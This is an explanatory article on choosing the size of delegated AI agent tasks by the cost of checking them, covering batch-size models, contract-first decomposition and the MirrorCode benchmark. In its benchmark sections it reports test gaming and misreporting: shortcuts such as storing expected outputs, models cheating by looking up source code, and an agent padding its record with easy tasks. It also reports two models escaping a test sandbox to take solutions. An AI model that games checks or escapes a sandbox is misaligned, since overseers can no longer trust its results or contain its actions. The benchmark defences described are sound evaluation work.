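# Choosing the size of delegated AI tasks by how cheaply the result can be checked

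## How the cost of checking bears on the size of a task

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps, for example to run code or search files, without a person approving each step. People give agents tasks ranging from a one-line correction to a complete program, and must decide how much to delegate before seeing the result. A common approach is to base that decision on how easily the result can be checked. If a test can show within seconds whether the work is right, a person can delegate a large task and lose little if the agent fails. But some work can only be judged by an expert reading it slowly, which may take the expert longer than doing the work would have.

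A *unit of work* is the piece that an agent receives in one go and that someone accepts or rejects as a whole. A *check* is any procedure, automatic or human, that decides whether to accept it. Someone may first have to build the check, by writing tests or collecting examples, and each run then takes time, money or attention. The effort of building a check can differ greatly from the effort of running it. A set of tests may take a week to write and a second to run, while reading a colleague's code needs no preparation but takes an afternoon for each new piece.

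### Five ways to check a sorting program

Suppose an agent has written a program that sorts lists of numbers. In a *golden-output check*, its output must exactly match the recorded output of a *reference program*, an existing program whose behaviour counts as correct. The tester runs an old, trusted sorter on a few hundred lists, stores the results, and compares them with the new program's output. For the input 3, 1, 2, the new program must give 1, 2, 3. This check takes minutes to build if an old sorter is available, but the new program can still fail on any list the tester didn't record.

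A *property test* checks a program's output against a rule on many generated inputs, so it needs no reference program. For a sorter, the rule is that each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it, and that the output holds the same numbers as the input. A tester who forgets the second part will accept a program that always returns an empty list.

An *end-to-end test* runs the whole system as a user would and checks only the final result. If the sorter is part of an address book, the test opens the address book, clicks "sort by age" and checks the order on the screen. This catches faults in how the parts fit together, but a failure could come from the sorter, the button or the database.

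A *formal proof* covers every possible input. Somebody writes the sorting rule as a mathematical statement about the code, a person or an agent writes the proof, and a program called a proof checker confirms each step. This confirmation is usually quick, but the statement and the proof can take far longer to write than the sorter did.

In *human review*, a person reads the code and may notice that the sorter will take hours on a million entries, or that the agent has changed an unrelated file. *Verification-First Engineering*, a guide for programmers who use agents, treats human reading as the only check that catches design faults and unintended changes of scope. Each new piece of code needs its own full review, and longer code takes more effort to review.

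### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

Many tasks take much less effort to check than to do. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, describes this in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. A team needs years to write the code behind a site such as Instagram, but any layperson can soon tell whether the site works. That check covers only what a visitor can see, so it would miss a fault that leaks passwords. Other tasks take about as long to check as to do. Adding two 900-digit numbers is one example, and Wei thinks following someone else's data-processing program takes about as long as writing one. Checking can also take longer than the work, as it can when someone fact-checks an essay or spends years testing a diet that took one sentence to propose.

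People can make results easier to check by preparing in advance. Anyone with the answer key can mark a competition problem at a glance, and with enough test cases nobody has to read the code line by line. In both cases somebody has to do the work of building the check first, so that each use of it takes little effort.

Wei's *verifier's law* holds that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He names five conditions:

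- people agree on what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes a few seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at the same time;
- the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely;
- the check can rank solutions by how good they are.

The law concerns training, in which a model makes a vast number of attempts and learns from each verdict. A person who delegates a single job can do without some of Wei's five conditions. Someone with one report to judge, for example, has little use for checking thousands of solutions at once. But that person needs agreement on what counts as good, and a verdict that follows quality, just as much as training does. *Properties of tasks that are good for Agents* (2026), a short practitioner's list, gives similar conditions and adds one that bears on size: improvements should stack, so that two changes that each help also help together.

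In *Agentics*, Clifford, the technical head of the software company Nori, bases the decision on how much time and expertise the work takes to implement and how much it takes to verify. When both are low, the approach hardly matters. When code is hard to write but easy to verify, he delegates freely. When it is easy to write but hard to verify, he takes part in every step so that he understands the result by the time it exists. The danger is greatest when both are hard. An agent may produce in an hour what would take a person weeks, which tempts people to keep trying until something looks right. They then face a demanding verification without the understanding they would have gained by building it themselves.

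Clifford also says that every feature a team ships without a matching check makes later features harder to verify, a burden he calls verification debt. He recommends having agents build the checks too. For one tool he was writing, it took about two extra hours to write down the rules the program must always obey and to set up nightly fuzzing, which feeds a program random inputs to make it fail. This is one programmer's estimate for one tool, but it shows how far the time needed to build a check can fall.

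His two costs leave out the chance that the agent fails. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania, includes it. His rule in *Management as AI superpower* compares the time a person would need to do the task with the time it takes to request, wait for and evaluate an AI's version, possibly several times. If a one-hour task takes thirty minutes to check, delegation breaks even at a 50% chance of success, counting only checking time. Time spent writing the request raises that figure. With the same check, delegating a ten-hour task could still save time after many failed attempts.

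Mollick applies the rule to *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's collection of professional tasks. Experts needed about seven hours to do a task and one hour to check an AI's attempt, and GPT-5.2 matched or beat the expert 72% of the time. Prompting, checking and redoing the failures by hand would save an average of three hours per task. Redoing the failed 28% takes about two hours per task when averaged over all tasks, twice as long as checking.

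*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) shows that such savings are limited because a job can never take less time than requesting, waiting and checking. OpenAI announced that frontier models could complete GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but review time alone limited GPT-5's speed-up to at most 3.6 times. Including the time to redo failed tasks reduced it to between 1.12 and 1.39 times. A quicker check would have raised the 3.6 limit, whereas a faster model would not. In Lijo's model of how much checking is worthwhile, a quicker check would also have let fewer errors through.

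### A model of batch size

None of these rules yields a size. The model below does, under simple assumptions; it is this reference's own illustration. An agent does a batch of *n* steps in a row. Each step costs *a* and comes out right with probability *q*, whatever happened before. One check, at cost *c*, then establishes without fail whether all *n* steps are right. If any step is wrong, the agent throws the batch away and starts again. An attempt therefore costs c + n·a and succeeds with probability q^n, so the agent needs 1/q^n attempts on average. Spread over the *n* steps, this gives:

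cost per accepted step = (c + n·a) / (n·q^n)

A larger batch spreads the effort of one check over more steps, but the chance that the batch contains no errors falls exponentially as it grows.

When a check takes the same time whatever the batch size, a longer check favours larger batches. Suppose *q* is 0.95 and *a* is one minute. If the check takes one minute, the best batch is 4 steps. If it takes 20 minutes, the best batch is 12 steps, although the agent gets only 54% of such batches right. With the 20-minute check, each accepted step takes 4.9 minutes in batches of 12, compared with 22 minutes if every step is checked separately and 18 minutes in batches of 50.

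The check may take longer as the batch grows. If a reviewer has to consider how each step interacts with every other, so that checking n steps takes 20 + n² minutes, the best batch size falls back to 4 steps.

| Time for one check | Best batch | Cost per accepted step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 4 steps | 1.5 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 12 steps | 4.9 minutes |
| 20 minutes + 1 per step | 10 steps | 6.7 minutes |
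| 20 + n² minutes | 4 steps | 12.3 minutes |

Smaller tasks make more sense when the effort of checking grows faster than the work, as it often does when people read tangled code. Google DeepMind has proposed a stricter rule, contract-first decomposition, which requires people to split a task until they can precisely verify the outcome of each part.

The best batch size also depends on how good the agent is and how long the check takes to build. A better agent supports bigger batches. With a 20-minute check, raising *q* to 0.99 increases the best size from 12 steps to 36. The time spent building a check is spread over the number of runs. If a check takes two hours to build and a minute to run, it averages 21 minutes per run over six runs, and the best batch is 12 steps. Over 120 runs, it averages two minutes per run, and the best batch is 5 steps.

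Computer engineers faced this trade-off long before AI agents existed. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) deals with long computations that stop at intervals to save their state. Saving more often takes more time but reduces the work lost when an error occurs. The total waste is smallest when the time spent saving equals the time lost to errors. This gives Young's formula, in which the best interval between saves grows with the square root of the product of the time each save takes and the average time between errors.

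Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derived the batch formula for AI agents and tested it on GPT-6 Astra, which got 4.9% of steps wrong in chains of 16 arithmetic steps. When a check cost 1, 4 and 16 times as much as a step, the lowest-cost intervals among those tested were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as the formula had predicted. At the highest checking cost, it was therefore best to check only once, at the end. They also proved that if the cost of a check is purely proportional to the length of the batch, checking every step is best, because waiting saves nothing and risks more rework.

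The conditions favored the formula, because the check was a program that could not err and the steps were uniform sums. Even so, error rates varied sharply from one point in a chain to another. Real checks also accept some wrong work, and Zhao and colleagues worked out a mixed policy for that case. In their example, using a cheap, fallible check after every step and a reliable one every 51 steps cost 1.41 units per step, compared with 1.81 for the reliable check alone and 1.63 for the cheap one alone. *Verification-First Engineering* gives similar advice, based on practice: after each edit, run the cheapest check that could prove the work wrong, and leave system tests and human reading for later.

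At one extreme, the batch is a single step. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves discs between pegs one at a time. With 20 discs it takes just over a million moves, and a system that errs on 1% of moves will on average fail after about a hundred. The researchers had a language model answer each move separately, and repeated the call until one answer led by a fixed number of votes. By their formula, which assumes a single rival answer, a lead of three votes cuts the error rate from one in 20 to about one in 7,000. The system finished the puzzle without a mistake. Voting worked as a check because the calls were cheap and the right move was the likeliest answer at every step. Few jobs divide so neatly, and the researchers took the division into steps as given.

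The formula describes the stretch of work between two checks, which can be much shorter than the job a person hands over. An agent that can run the tests itself may test after every few edits, and the person then judges only the finished program. A check that takes little effort to run therefore favours small batches within the agent's work and also lets the person hand over a large task.

### Repairing and restarting

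So far, the agent has had to redo the whole batch after a failed check. Batches can be larger when the check also shows where the error is, because the agent can then repair the work instead of restarting it. In the same illustrative model, if a 20-minute check identifies the first wrong step and the agent keeps everything before it, the best batch size rises from 12 steps to 28, and the time per accepted step falls from 4.9 minutes to 3.5. If the check identifies every wrong step and the agent can replace each one without disturbing the others, batch size no longer has an upper limit. A batch of 100 steps then takes about 1.5 minutes per accepted step, compared with more than 200 if the agent had to restart. Repairing steps separately requires that they do not depend on one another, much like the improvements that stack in the practitioner's list.

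*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) applies the more cautious version to written reasoning. Once the model has traced an error to a step, it keeps the earlier steps and regenerates the rest. In programming, many faults are local enough to need even less rework. *Trellis* (2026) examined errors reported by a compiler, the program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. In 40 to 60% of the successful repairs, changes within the passage the agent had just edited were enough to fix the error.

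How well a model repairs its code depends on what the failure message contains. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models up to five attempts at short programming exercises and showed them the error after each failure. On one set of exercises, they repaired about 77% of the errors that named an undefined variable or function. They repaired about 45% of the failures in which the program ran but gave a wrong answer, where the message revealed little about the cause. On four of the models, repair also used 11 to 54% fewer tokens (the chunks of text by which providers measure usage) than fresh attempts, partly because repair stopped at the first success while the comparison drew five fresh programs per exercise.

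With that difference removed, small models did better by restarting. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) let both methods stop as soon as a program passed. The smallest of three related models solved 74.9% of exercises when it started afresh and 68.8% when it saw its failed program and the test output. For the largest, the figures were 82.0% and 81.0%, too close to be a meaningful difference. A model that sees its failed program tends to copy it. Between 33% and 68% of such retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh ones. Across two model families, the disadvantage of seeing the failed program shrank from 13.8 percentage points to 1.9 as the quality of first attempts rose. All these models are far weaker than the agents of late 2026, and the exercises were single functions, so starting afresh discarded little work. Restarting a program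 of thousands of lines throws away far more correct work, so the case for repair grows with the size of the unit.

The timing of a check also affects whether the model can fix the error. *Executing as You Generate* (2026) ran code while the model was still writing it and interrupted the model at the first error. On three sets of data-analysis tasks, models fixed the error 2.1 to 44.3 percentage points more often from the unfinished code than from the complete program. In 27 cases, only the complete program led to a fix, and in 63% of those the interruption had cut off code that the repair needed.

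## Google DeepMind's rule for splitting work until each part can be checked

The batch formula assumes that a job is already divided into steps. Most jobs start as a single request, such as "add a way to import contacts", and the person delegating has to decide how to divide it. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose splitting a job until each part can be checked with the methods available. They have in mind large networks in which agents and people hire one another, but their rule applies equally to one person with one agent.

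### How the rule works

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task, such as its complexity, the harm a failure would do and whether anyone can undo the result. One of them is *verifiability*, meaning how difficult and costly it is to confirm the outcome. A delegator can accept a mathematical proof, which is highly verifiable, from a stranger because checking it shows whether it is correct. Open-ended research is hard to verify, so it needs a highly trusted worker or expensive human oversight.

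*Contract-first decomposition* makes verifiability a condition of delegating at all, and the two sides must agree on a precise check before work starts. Where a task fails the condition, the delegator splits it:

1. Propose a way to divide the job into parts.
2. Ask of each part whether its outcome is too subjective, too costly or too complex to verify.
3. Split any such part again, and ask the same of the pieces.
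4. Stop when every part matches an available check, such as a formal proof or a unit test (an automatic test of one small piece of code).

A careful delegator drafts several ways to split the task, gets estimates of cost, duration and success rate for each, and keeps the alternatives in case the chosen one fails. Some parts of the task go to people rather than AI.

The contract for each part also specifies the evidence that the worker must supply, and a worker that cannot supply it has to decline the job. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) describes contracts of this kind for small jobs, such as copying a file to a second site and confirming that it arrived. Each contract has a condition that a program can test, a start time, a deadline, a responsible component and a recovery plan. The evidence must come from a source independent of the agent. An operator creates the contract by filling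 in a template. Deriving a contract from a free-form goal is a separate problem, which a delegator faces each time it splits a task.

### When splitting costs more than it saves

Every extra part needs its own negotiation, contract and check. Tomašev and colleagues use *delegation overhead* to mean the total of this work and the computing time the delegator spends on planning. Because of this overhead, short, predictable tasks of little consequence fall below a *complexity floor* and are not worth delegating under the full procedure. Correcting a typo is one example, because specifying a test for the correction takes longer than making it. Deleting a customer database also takes seconds, but a mistake would be serious, so the procedure still applies.

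Each round of splitting makes the parts shorter and more predictable, which moves them closer to the floor. The rule gives a usable size only if the largest part that someone can verify is still large enough to justify the overhead of delegating it. If a lawyer can verify a memo only sentence by sentence, writing a delegation contract for each sentence would take longer than writing the memo.

Tomašev and colleagues give no figure for the floor and report no experiment. The nearest test comes from an earlier paper by Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025). *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* describes VeriMAP, a system in which a strong model splits a task and writes checks for each part, and a weaker model does the work. On grade-school mathematics problems, the weaker model scored 90% alone, 57% when the strong model split the work but no checks were used, and 94% when the strong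 model's checks were added.

The benefit over one strong agent was much smaller. GPT-4.1 alone scored 92% on the same problems. On a set of hard programming tasks, it scored 36% and VeriMAP scored 41%. On a question-answering set, VeriMAP scored 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, while Claude Sonnet 4 alone scored 84%. The researchers suggest that when a model already does a task well, making a good plan can be harder than solving the problem directly. These models are now old, but the result fits the idea of a floor and implies that the floor rises as agents improve.

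### Checking along a chain

Suppose A delegates a large part to agent B, and B delegates a piece of it to C. A has no agreement with C and may be unable to see C's work. Under the scheme of Tomašev and colleagues, B verifies C's piece, includes it in its own result, and sends A that result with a signed record of the check. A then verifies B's own work and uses the record to confirm that B verified C's. If C's piece later causes a loss, A holds B liable, and B seeks compensation from C.

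This keeps A's effort manageable because A does not have to repeat every check below it. But the signature shows only that a check took place. If B's tests are too weak to find C's mistake, the mistake reaches A with a valid record attached. A therefore needs a reason to trust B's checking, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a third party certify it.

Google DeepMind also accepts that some checks will fail. People can disagree about a subjective task even when they share a precise scoring guide, and an error may surface long after someone has accepted the work. It proposes that the worker deposit money before starting. The work then counts as successful unless the delegator challenges it within a set period and puts up a matching sum. A panel of human experts or AI agents settles disputes that a program cannot. An error that surfaces after the period has ended still lowers the worker's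 reputation. These arrangements decide who bears a loss and encourage careful work, but they don't help the delegator notice errors.

### A job that splits well

In a hypothetical address book app, the task "add a feature that imports contacts from a spreadsheet" is too vague to verify, so its owner divides it into reading the file, rejecting faulty rows, handling duplicates, saving the contacts and reporting the result. Four of these parts have obvious tests, but handling duplicates does not, because people differ about what is sensible. The owner therefore splits that part again. She chooses the rule herself, and an agent can then apply it.

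| Part | Check |
|---|---|
| Read the file | The rows match those that a trusted spreadsheet program reads |
| Reject faulty rows | Unit tests on a list of good and bad rows |
| Choose a rule for duplicates | The owner decides: same email address, same person |
| Apply the rule | Unit tests on pairs of contacts |
| Save the contacts | After an interrupted save, the address book is unchanged |
| Report the result | Rows added, merged and rejected add up to the rows in the file |

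The splitting ends after two rounds, but one risk remains. The part that reads the file might pass on dates with the day first while the part that saves them expects the month first, and both could still pass their own tests. The owner can catch this with an end-to-end test that imports a prepared file and compares the address book with the expected contents. That test takes little effort because she already had to decide what the feature should do when she split the work.

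### A job that does not

Suppose a publisher asks an agent to plan a study of whether its reading app improves children's comprehension. The publisher splits the plan into a literature review, a sample-size calculation, a choice of reading test and a recruitment schedule. Each part passes its check. A reviewer confirms that the cited papers support the review, a second program reproduces the calculation, the reading test has published reliability figures, and the schools on the schedule have agreed to take part.

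Researchers following this plan still could not answer the question. The reading test is a good one, but it measures how quickly children recognize single words, which is the wrong thing for this study. Every school on the schedule also already uses the app, so there is no comparison group. Splitting the parts further would not reveal either fault.

The publisher could add another part, "confirm that the plan answers the question". To verify that, a researcher must read the whole plan and judge it, which the splitting was meant to avoid. Dividing this part into "does the test fit the question?" and "do the schools fit the question?" produces two tasks that need the same researcher. The splitting can continue without ever reaching a check that a program can run, and the rule has no stopping point. VeriMAP stops only because its designers limited it to three attempts at each part and five rounds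 of planning, after which it reports failure.

### Why passing parts may not add up

Let G be the goal of a job, and let C₁ to Cₖ mean that each of its *k* parts passes its check. Contract-first decomposition ensures that all these checks exist. The person who delegated the job also needs to know that passing them is enough:

C₁ and C₂ and … and Cₖ together imply G

The recursion does not test this implication, which matters most where the rule is most needed, because the delegator split the job after finding G too hard to verify directly. The implication holds in the Towers of Hanoi run by Meyerson and colleagues, since under the puzzle's rules a correct sequence of moves is a solution, but it is false in the reading study. Tomašev and colleagues recognize a similar problem when they discuss security. A malicious user can divide a harmful project into tasks that each look innocent, so that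 the harm appears only when the results are combined.

Some failures of this kind happen because errors accumulate, as the batch formula describes. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, notes that agents often meet most of the constraints on a travel plan but still fail the plan as a whole. Doing the parts better would fix such failures.

A model can also fail at a whole task when it can solve every part. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) divided 354 mathematics problems into steps and gave six models up to eight attempts at each step and each full problem. In 33 to 48% of cases, depending on the model, the model solved every step separately but never solved the full problem, even when given the list of steps and their answers. Removing suspected grading errors reduced the range to 24 to 37%. The researchers had selected problems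 on which a small model showed this pattern, so the figures do not describe mathematics in general, and current models are much stronger. Splitting did better in a pilot with ten programming problems, where attempts succeeded 6.5% of the time without help, 41% with a list of steps, and 89% when the model also received working code for the steps.

Software faults often come from what one part assumes about another. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had two agents each write half the functions of a class, a program component whose functions share stored data. Working from a full description, the two agents produced merged code that passed 58% of the tests, compared with 89% for one agent writing everything. He had made conflict likely by telling one agent to store data as lists and the other as dictionaries, and by hiding the code that sets up the shared data from both. Agents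 can also make such mistakes without being given conflicting instructions. In *GameSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents inside running games, an agent was asked to repair an add-on for the card game Balatro. Its code added three new cards only if a component of the add-on loader was a function. The loader supplied that component in another form, so the cards never appeared. Tests that called the add-on's functions directly, outside the game, would have missed the fault.

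### Checking the joins

A defender of the rule can answer that assembling the parts is also a task and should have its own contract. Chacón Sartori's results support this. He gave a third agent conflicting halves of a class, written from bare function signatures, and the full description of the class. The merged code passed 89% of the tests, as many as one agent working alone. Without that description, an automatically generated list of the conflicts made no difference. The agent that assembles the parts therefore needs to know the goal of the whole job.

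Checks on agreed interfaces also help, but only for the code they cover. *AECP* (2026) describes CodeTeam, a system whose agents share such agreements while they work in parallel. CodeTeam detects a departure from an agreement only if a test uses the affected code. With formal proofs, the delegator can have a program confirm the implication itself, but somebody must first write specifications that fit together. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Local Success Does Not Compose* that language models struggled to do this for programs of two to five interacting functions.

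Where no automatic check exists, Tomašev and colleagues allow the delegator to assign a part to a person. In *How agents can delegate better*, a post for Google Cloud, Tomasev and Yadav (2026) concede that it may not always be possible to make a plan in which everything can be graded reliably. They use the parts that can't be graded reliably as a guide to where human time is best spent. In the reading study, that would mean paying a researcher to judge whether the plan answers the question and leaving programs to check the citations and arithmetic. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests for review start approving them without proper attention, so the number of requests has to stay low.

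The delegator can also rely on a trusted worker. Google DeepMind's framework bases trust largely on a worker's record of earlier tasks, but the company notes that an agent could improve its record by accepting only easy ones. A good record on work that is easy to check is also weak evidence of how an agent will do on work that is hard to check. Under the reply as a whole, the rule still works as a method of planning, but not every delegated outcome needs a precise check. Jobs like the reading study can then be only as large as a competent person can judge as a whole.

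### Two later proposals

*DelegateEval* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for evaluating platforms on which people set up agents to sell professional services. It adopts contract-first decomposition and adds a judgment of the whole. One example divides a study of the world market for electric and other new energy vehicles into lists of policies, tables of companies and products, a comparison of forecasts and a synthesis. Programs check that the tables are complete and the calculations correct. Independent reviewers decide whether the sources support the conclusions, whether the study mixes incompatible statistics and whether the synthesis answers the client's question. The complete study must then satisfy the original request, however many separate checks it has passed.

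Li and colleagues also say what to do when further splitting does not help. The evaluator can bring in a suitable expert, negotiate a narrower task before work begins, or decline to accept the result, but may not lower the requirements during the test. These options give the original rule the stopping point it lacks. Under this approach, someone still has to review every large job as a whole, although programs take over the routine checks. The framework has no dataset or results yet, so it is not known how much reviewing time it would save.

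Gowda (2026), in *Decompose, Don't Expand*, divides tasks on a different principle and does not cite the DeepMind paper. He gives ordinary software the parts that have a definite answer it can compute. The model receives those answers as fixed facts and does only the remaining parts, including any that have no definite answer. A program checks the model's output where possible.

He tested this on 88 requests to edit 3D scenes, using nine models. Software took over finding the objects a request referred to and, where the wording was clear, choosing the operation. The table shows scores for the smallest model and Claude Fable 5.1.

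| Part of the task | Smallest model, before | Smallest model, after | Fable 5.1, before | Fable 5.1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the objects | 5% | 91% | 68% | 91% |
| Choosing the operation | 9% | 86% | 100% | 86% |
| Naming an unlabelled object | 67% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| All requests | 27% | 85% | 89% | 90% |

The small model improved a lot and the strong one hardly at all. Fable 5.1 did worse at choosing the operation after the change, because the software was less accurate than the model it replaced. Fixed software makes a part predictable, but it limits how well a better model can do.

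The method requires someone to name the objects in advance, the one part of the task that Gowda could not automate. He expects the method to suit file systems, databases and other settings with named objects and a fixed set of operations, but doesn't claim the same for prose or images. He measured only one system, which he built himself.

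## MirrorCode, a test of rebuilding whole programs from their outputs

A job doesn't need to be split if someone can already check the whole result. This is possible when the job is to rebuild existing software, because the original's outputs show what the new version has to do. The MirrorCode benchmark uses such a check to measure how large a program an agent can write alone. The research group Epoch AI developed it with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Rein (2026) announced preliminary results for METR in *MirrorCode* in April 2026, and the full benchmark followed in June.

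The benchmark contains 25 existing command-line programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for bioinformatics and cryptography. An agent has to rebuild each one without seeing its code, but it may run the original any number of times.

### Building a golden-output check

Epoch AI took the test inputs from the programs' own test suites, real-world data and language models. The expected result for each input is the original program's output, including any error messages. Each program has hundreds to thousands of tests. The agent's version passes a test only if its output matches exactly, and the agent solves the task only if its version passes every test.

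This kind of check doesn't require anyone to work out the right answers, but the tester still has to choose inputs that exercise most of the program and remove tests that are unreliable or too easy. For instance, a program that prints the current time gives a different output on every run, so it would fail an exact comparison with its own earlier output.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a similar benchmark from Meta, dealt with both problems. An agent wrote the tests, and the researchers discarded any that the original program did not pass consistently. They also ran the tests on a dummy program that did no real work. On average, it passed 18.5% of the tests written without quality control and 3.7% of those written with software that flagged weak tests for revision. The researchers then removed the tests that the dummy still passed.

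The reference program's mistakes become part of the standard. If the original misspells an error message, the new version must misspell it too.

A perfect score is hard to achieve. If a new program has a 99.9% chance of passing each of 1,000 tests, independently of the others, it has a 37% chance of passing them all. At 99% per test, that chance falls to about one in 23,000. In practice, one fault often makes several tests fail, so perfect scores are more common than this calculation suggests.

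### One run from start to finish

One of the simpler programs in MirrorCode is a calendar utility. The agent starts with the program, its documentation and the visible tests. It has a command line, a text editor, a tool that scores its code on the visible tests, and another that submits the finished work. It has no internet access and cannot use libraries from outside. A run might go like this:

1. The agent reads the documentation and tries commands on the original. Some of the results are surprising. The traditional Unix calendar skips from 2 to 14 September 1752, when Britain changed calendars. An agent that applied the modern rules would get that month wrong, but it can print the month and look.
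2. It decides how to organise the new program and writes a first version in the language that the task specifies.
3. It runs the visible tests. A failure might come from a missing space at the end of a line. The agent corrects the code and tests again.
4. When the record of its work becomes too long for the model to process at once, the software that runs the agent condenses the record, and the agent continues.
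5. The agent submits its code. The benchmark copies the code to a separate *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, and runs all the tests there, including those the agent has never seen.

No person is involved between the first step and the last. Each failed test is for a specific command and input, so the agent can repair that part and keep the rest of its work, as in the repair model above.

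### How large a program agents have rebuilt

gotree is a toolkit for handling evolutionary trees in biology, with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. The researchers believe that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. With 40-hour weeks, the agent's work cost between about 40 cents and $3 for each hour of human work it replaced. The range is wide because the human time is an estimate.

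Under the benchmark's rule, gotree remained unsolved. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed an edge case in a rarely used command for changing date annotations. Someone who needed the toolkit would probably accept one of these versions and repair or avoid that command. They would have to look at the failure first, because even one failed test can point to a fundamental flaw, as Yang and colleagues warn.

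According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, all the tested models reliably rebuilt small programs such as uuid, which generates identifiers, but none fully solved any program in the largest category. Failed runs still typically passed at least 90% of the tests.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the benchmark's paper, which lists a larger success in which Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, an Apple configuration language with 61,000 lines of code. The two accounts are compatible if pkl, like gotree, fell just short of a perfect score. Across all models, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, and four more had a run above 99%. Agents struggled most with ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and also had particular trouble with a mathematics package and an email authentication library.

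Line count is only a rough guide to difficulty. The program qsv_select has 87,000 lines, more than pkl, but it only selects and reorders the columns of a table.

A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) objected that most of the tasks break down into many simple functions, which suit language models well. This is partly true of gotree, which has almost 50 tests per command on average, so an agent can treat it as about 40 small jobs, each with its own check. If every command gives the right output, the whole toolkit works. The objection applies less well to pkl, a language whose features people combine in ways that no list of commands covers.

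A single run on one of the largest tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600, without human intervention. If no model fully solved any of the largest programs, this run didn't fully solve its program either. But it took very little of anyone's time, and a person could pay for several such runs and keep one that passes.

In the June results, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 32%. The researchers estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Epoch AI now keeps a leaderboard, but its scores are not comparable with those in the paper. It leaves out the small programs, raises the budget for medium-sized ones from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens, and limits each attempt to seven days, which would have cut off the 19-day run. Claude Fable 5's reported score of 64% in August 2026 may therefore not mean a gain of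 eight percentage points over Opus 4.7.

### Guarding against shortcuts

An agent could pass the visible tests by storing the expected outputs and looking them up, without writing a real calendar or toolkit. Epoch AI designed the benchmark so that this and several other shortcuts would fail.

| Shortcut | Defence |
|---|---|
| Store the expected outputs in a table | Held-out tests, on average 34% of the total |
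| Call the original program and copy its output | The scoring sandbox does not contain the original |
| Interfere with the scoring | Scoring takes place outside the agent's sandbox |
| Find the source code or a ready-made library online | The agent has no internet access |

The held-out tests also catch honest mistakes. If a program has 2,000 tests, 680 of them (34%) are held out. A new version that is wrong on 1% of similar inputs has about a 0.1% chance of passing all 680, while one that is wrong on 0.1% passes about half the time. A perfect score therefore makes common faults unlikely but is weak evidence against rare ones.

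Held-out tests work only while the agent has no information about them. If a person reports each failure and asks for another attempt, the agent can fit its code to those cases too, so the person needs new tests after several rounds. The held-out inputs must also differ enough from the visible ones, or a rule that works only for inputs like the visible ones will pass both sets.

Epoch AI tested the defences by instructing agents to cheat, and none succeeded against the current version, though a more capable agent might. The defences in the table all depend on agents being unable to escape the sandbox. Clark describes an incident in July 2026 in which two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, gained internet access and took test solutions from the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

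ProgramBench provides evidence that blocking a shortcut works better than forbidding it. Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat. A panel of nine AI judges flagged cheating in 20 to 36% of tasks for the three stronger models, mostly because the model had looked up the source code. The judges disagreed on 40 to 57% of those models' tasks, so the researchers kept the internet blocked.

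The programs in MirrorCode are open source, so the models have probably seen their code in training, and a sandbox cannot undo that. Epoch AI screened for signs that models had memorised a program. Agents rebuilt several programs with no such signs and failed on some that had them, so memorisation does not explain most of the results, although it may have helped. The leaderboard also requires each program to be written in two languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada.

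In a related test, Yang and colleagues made agents write in a different programming language from the original program's. Scores fell for the two Claude Opus models, rose by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models and barely changed for the rest. The fall might have come from the models being less able to rely on remembered code, or from the new language being less suitable. Whether memory helps matters to anyone with private software, which no model has seen. Epoch AI expects its results to carry over to such code.

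### Faults that matching outputs misses

A program can match every recorded output and still be unfit for use. Yang and colleagues found that rebuilt programs that passed at least 75% of their tests had a median of 1,173 lines in 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the originals. Agents using the four models that the researchers examined closely wrote 10 to 29% as many functions as the original programmers, and the functions were longer. Shorter code can be an improvement, and some of the missing lines may belong to missing features. But these tests don't reward agents for writing code that people can follow, and code that is hard to follow causes problems for whoever has to change the program later.

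The tests also don't measure speed or memory use. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a rebuilt program could match the original's behaviour while running orders of magnitude slower or using far more memory. A time limit on each test would catch the slowest programs.

Security is harder to test with recorded outputs, because attackers look for inputs that nobody has tried. An email authentication library, for example, has to reject forged messages. If its tests include ten kinds of forgery, a new version can pass them all and still accept an eleventh kind.

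Even ordinary behaviour can go untested. *Line coverage* is the share of a program's lines that run at least once during testing. In a sample of 100 ProgramBench programs, the tests covered 79.7% of lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. For FFmpeg, a large program for processing audio and video, the ProgramBench tests covered only 46.7%. An agent could omit everything the remaining lines do and still pass. High coverage doesn't guarantee that a program is correct either, because a line that works for one input may fail for another.

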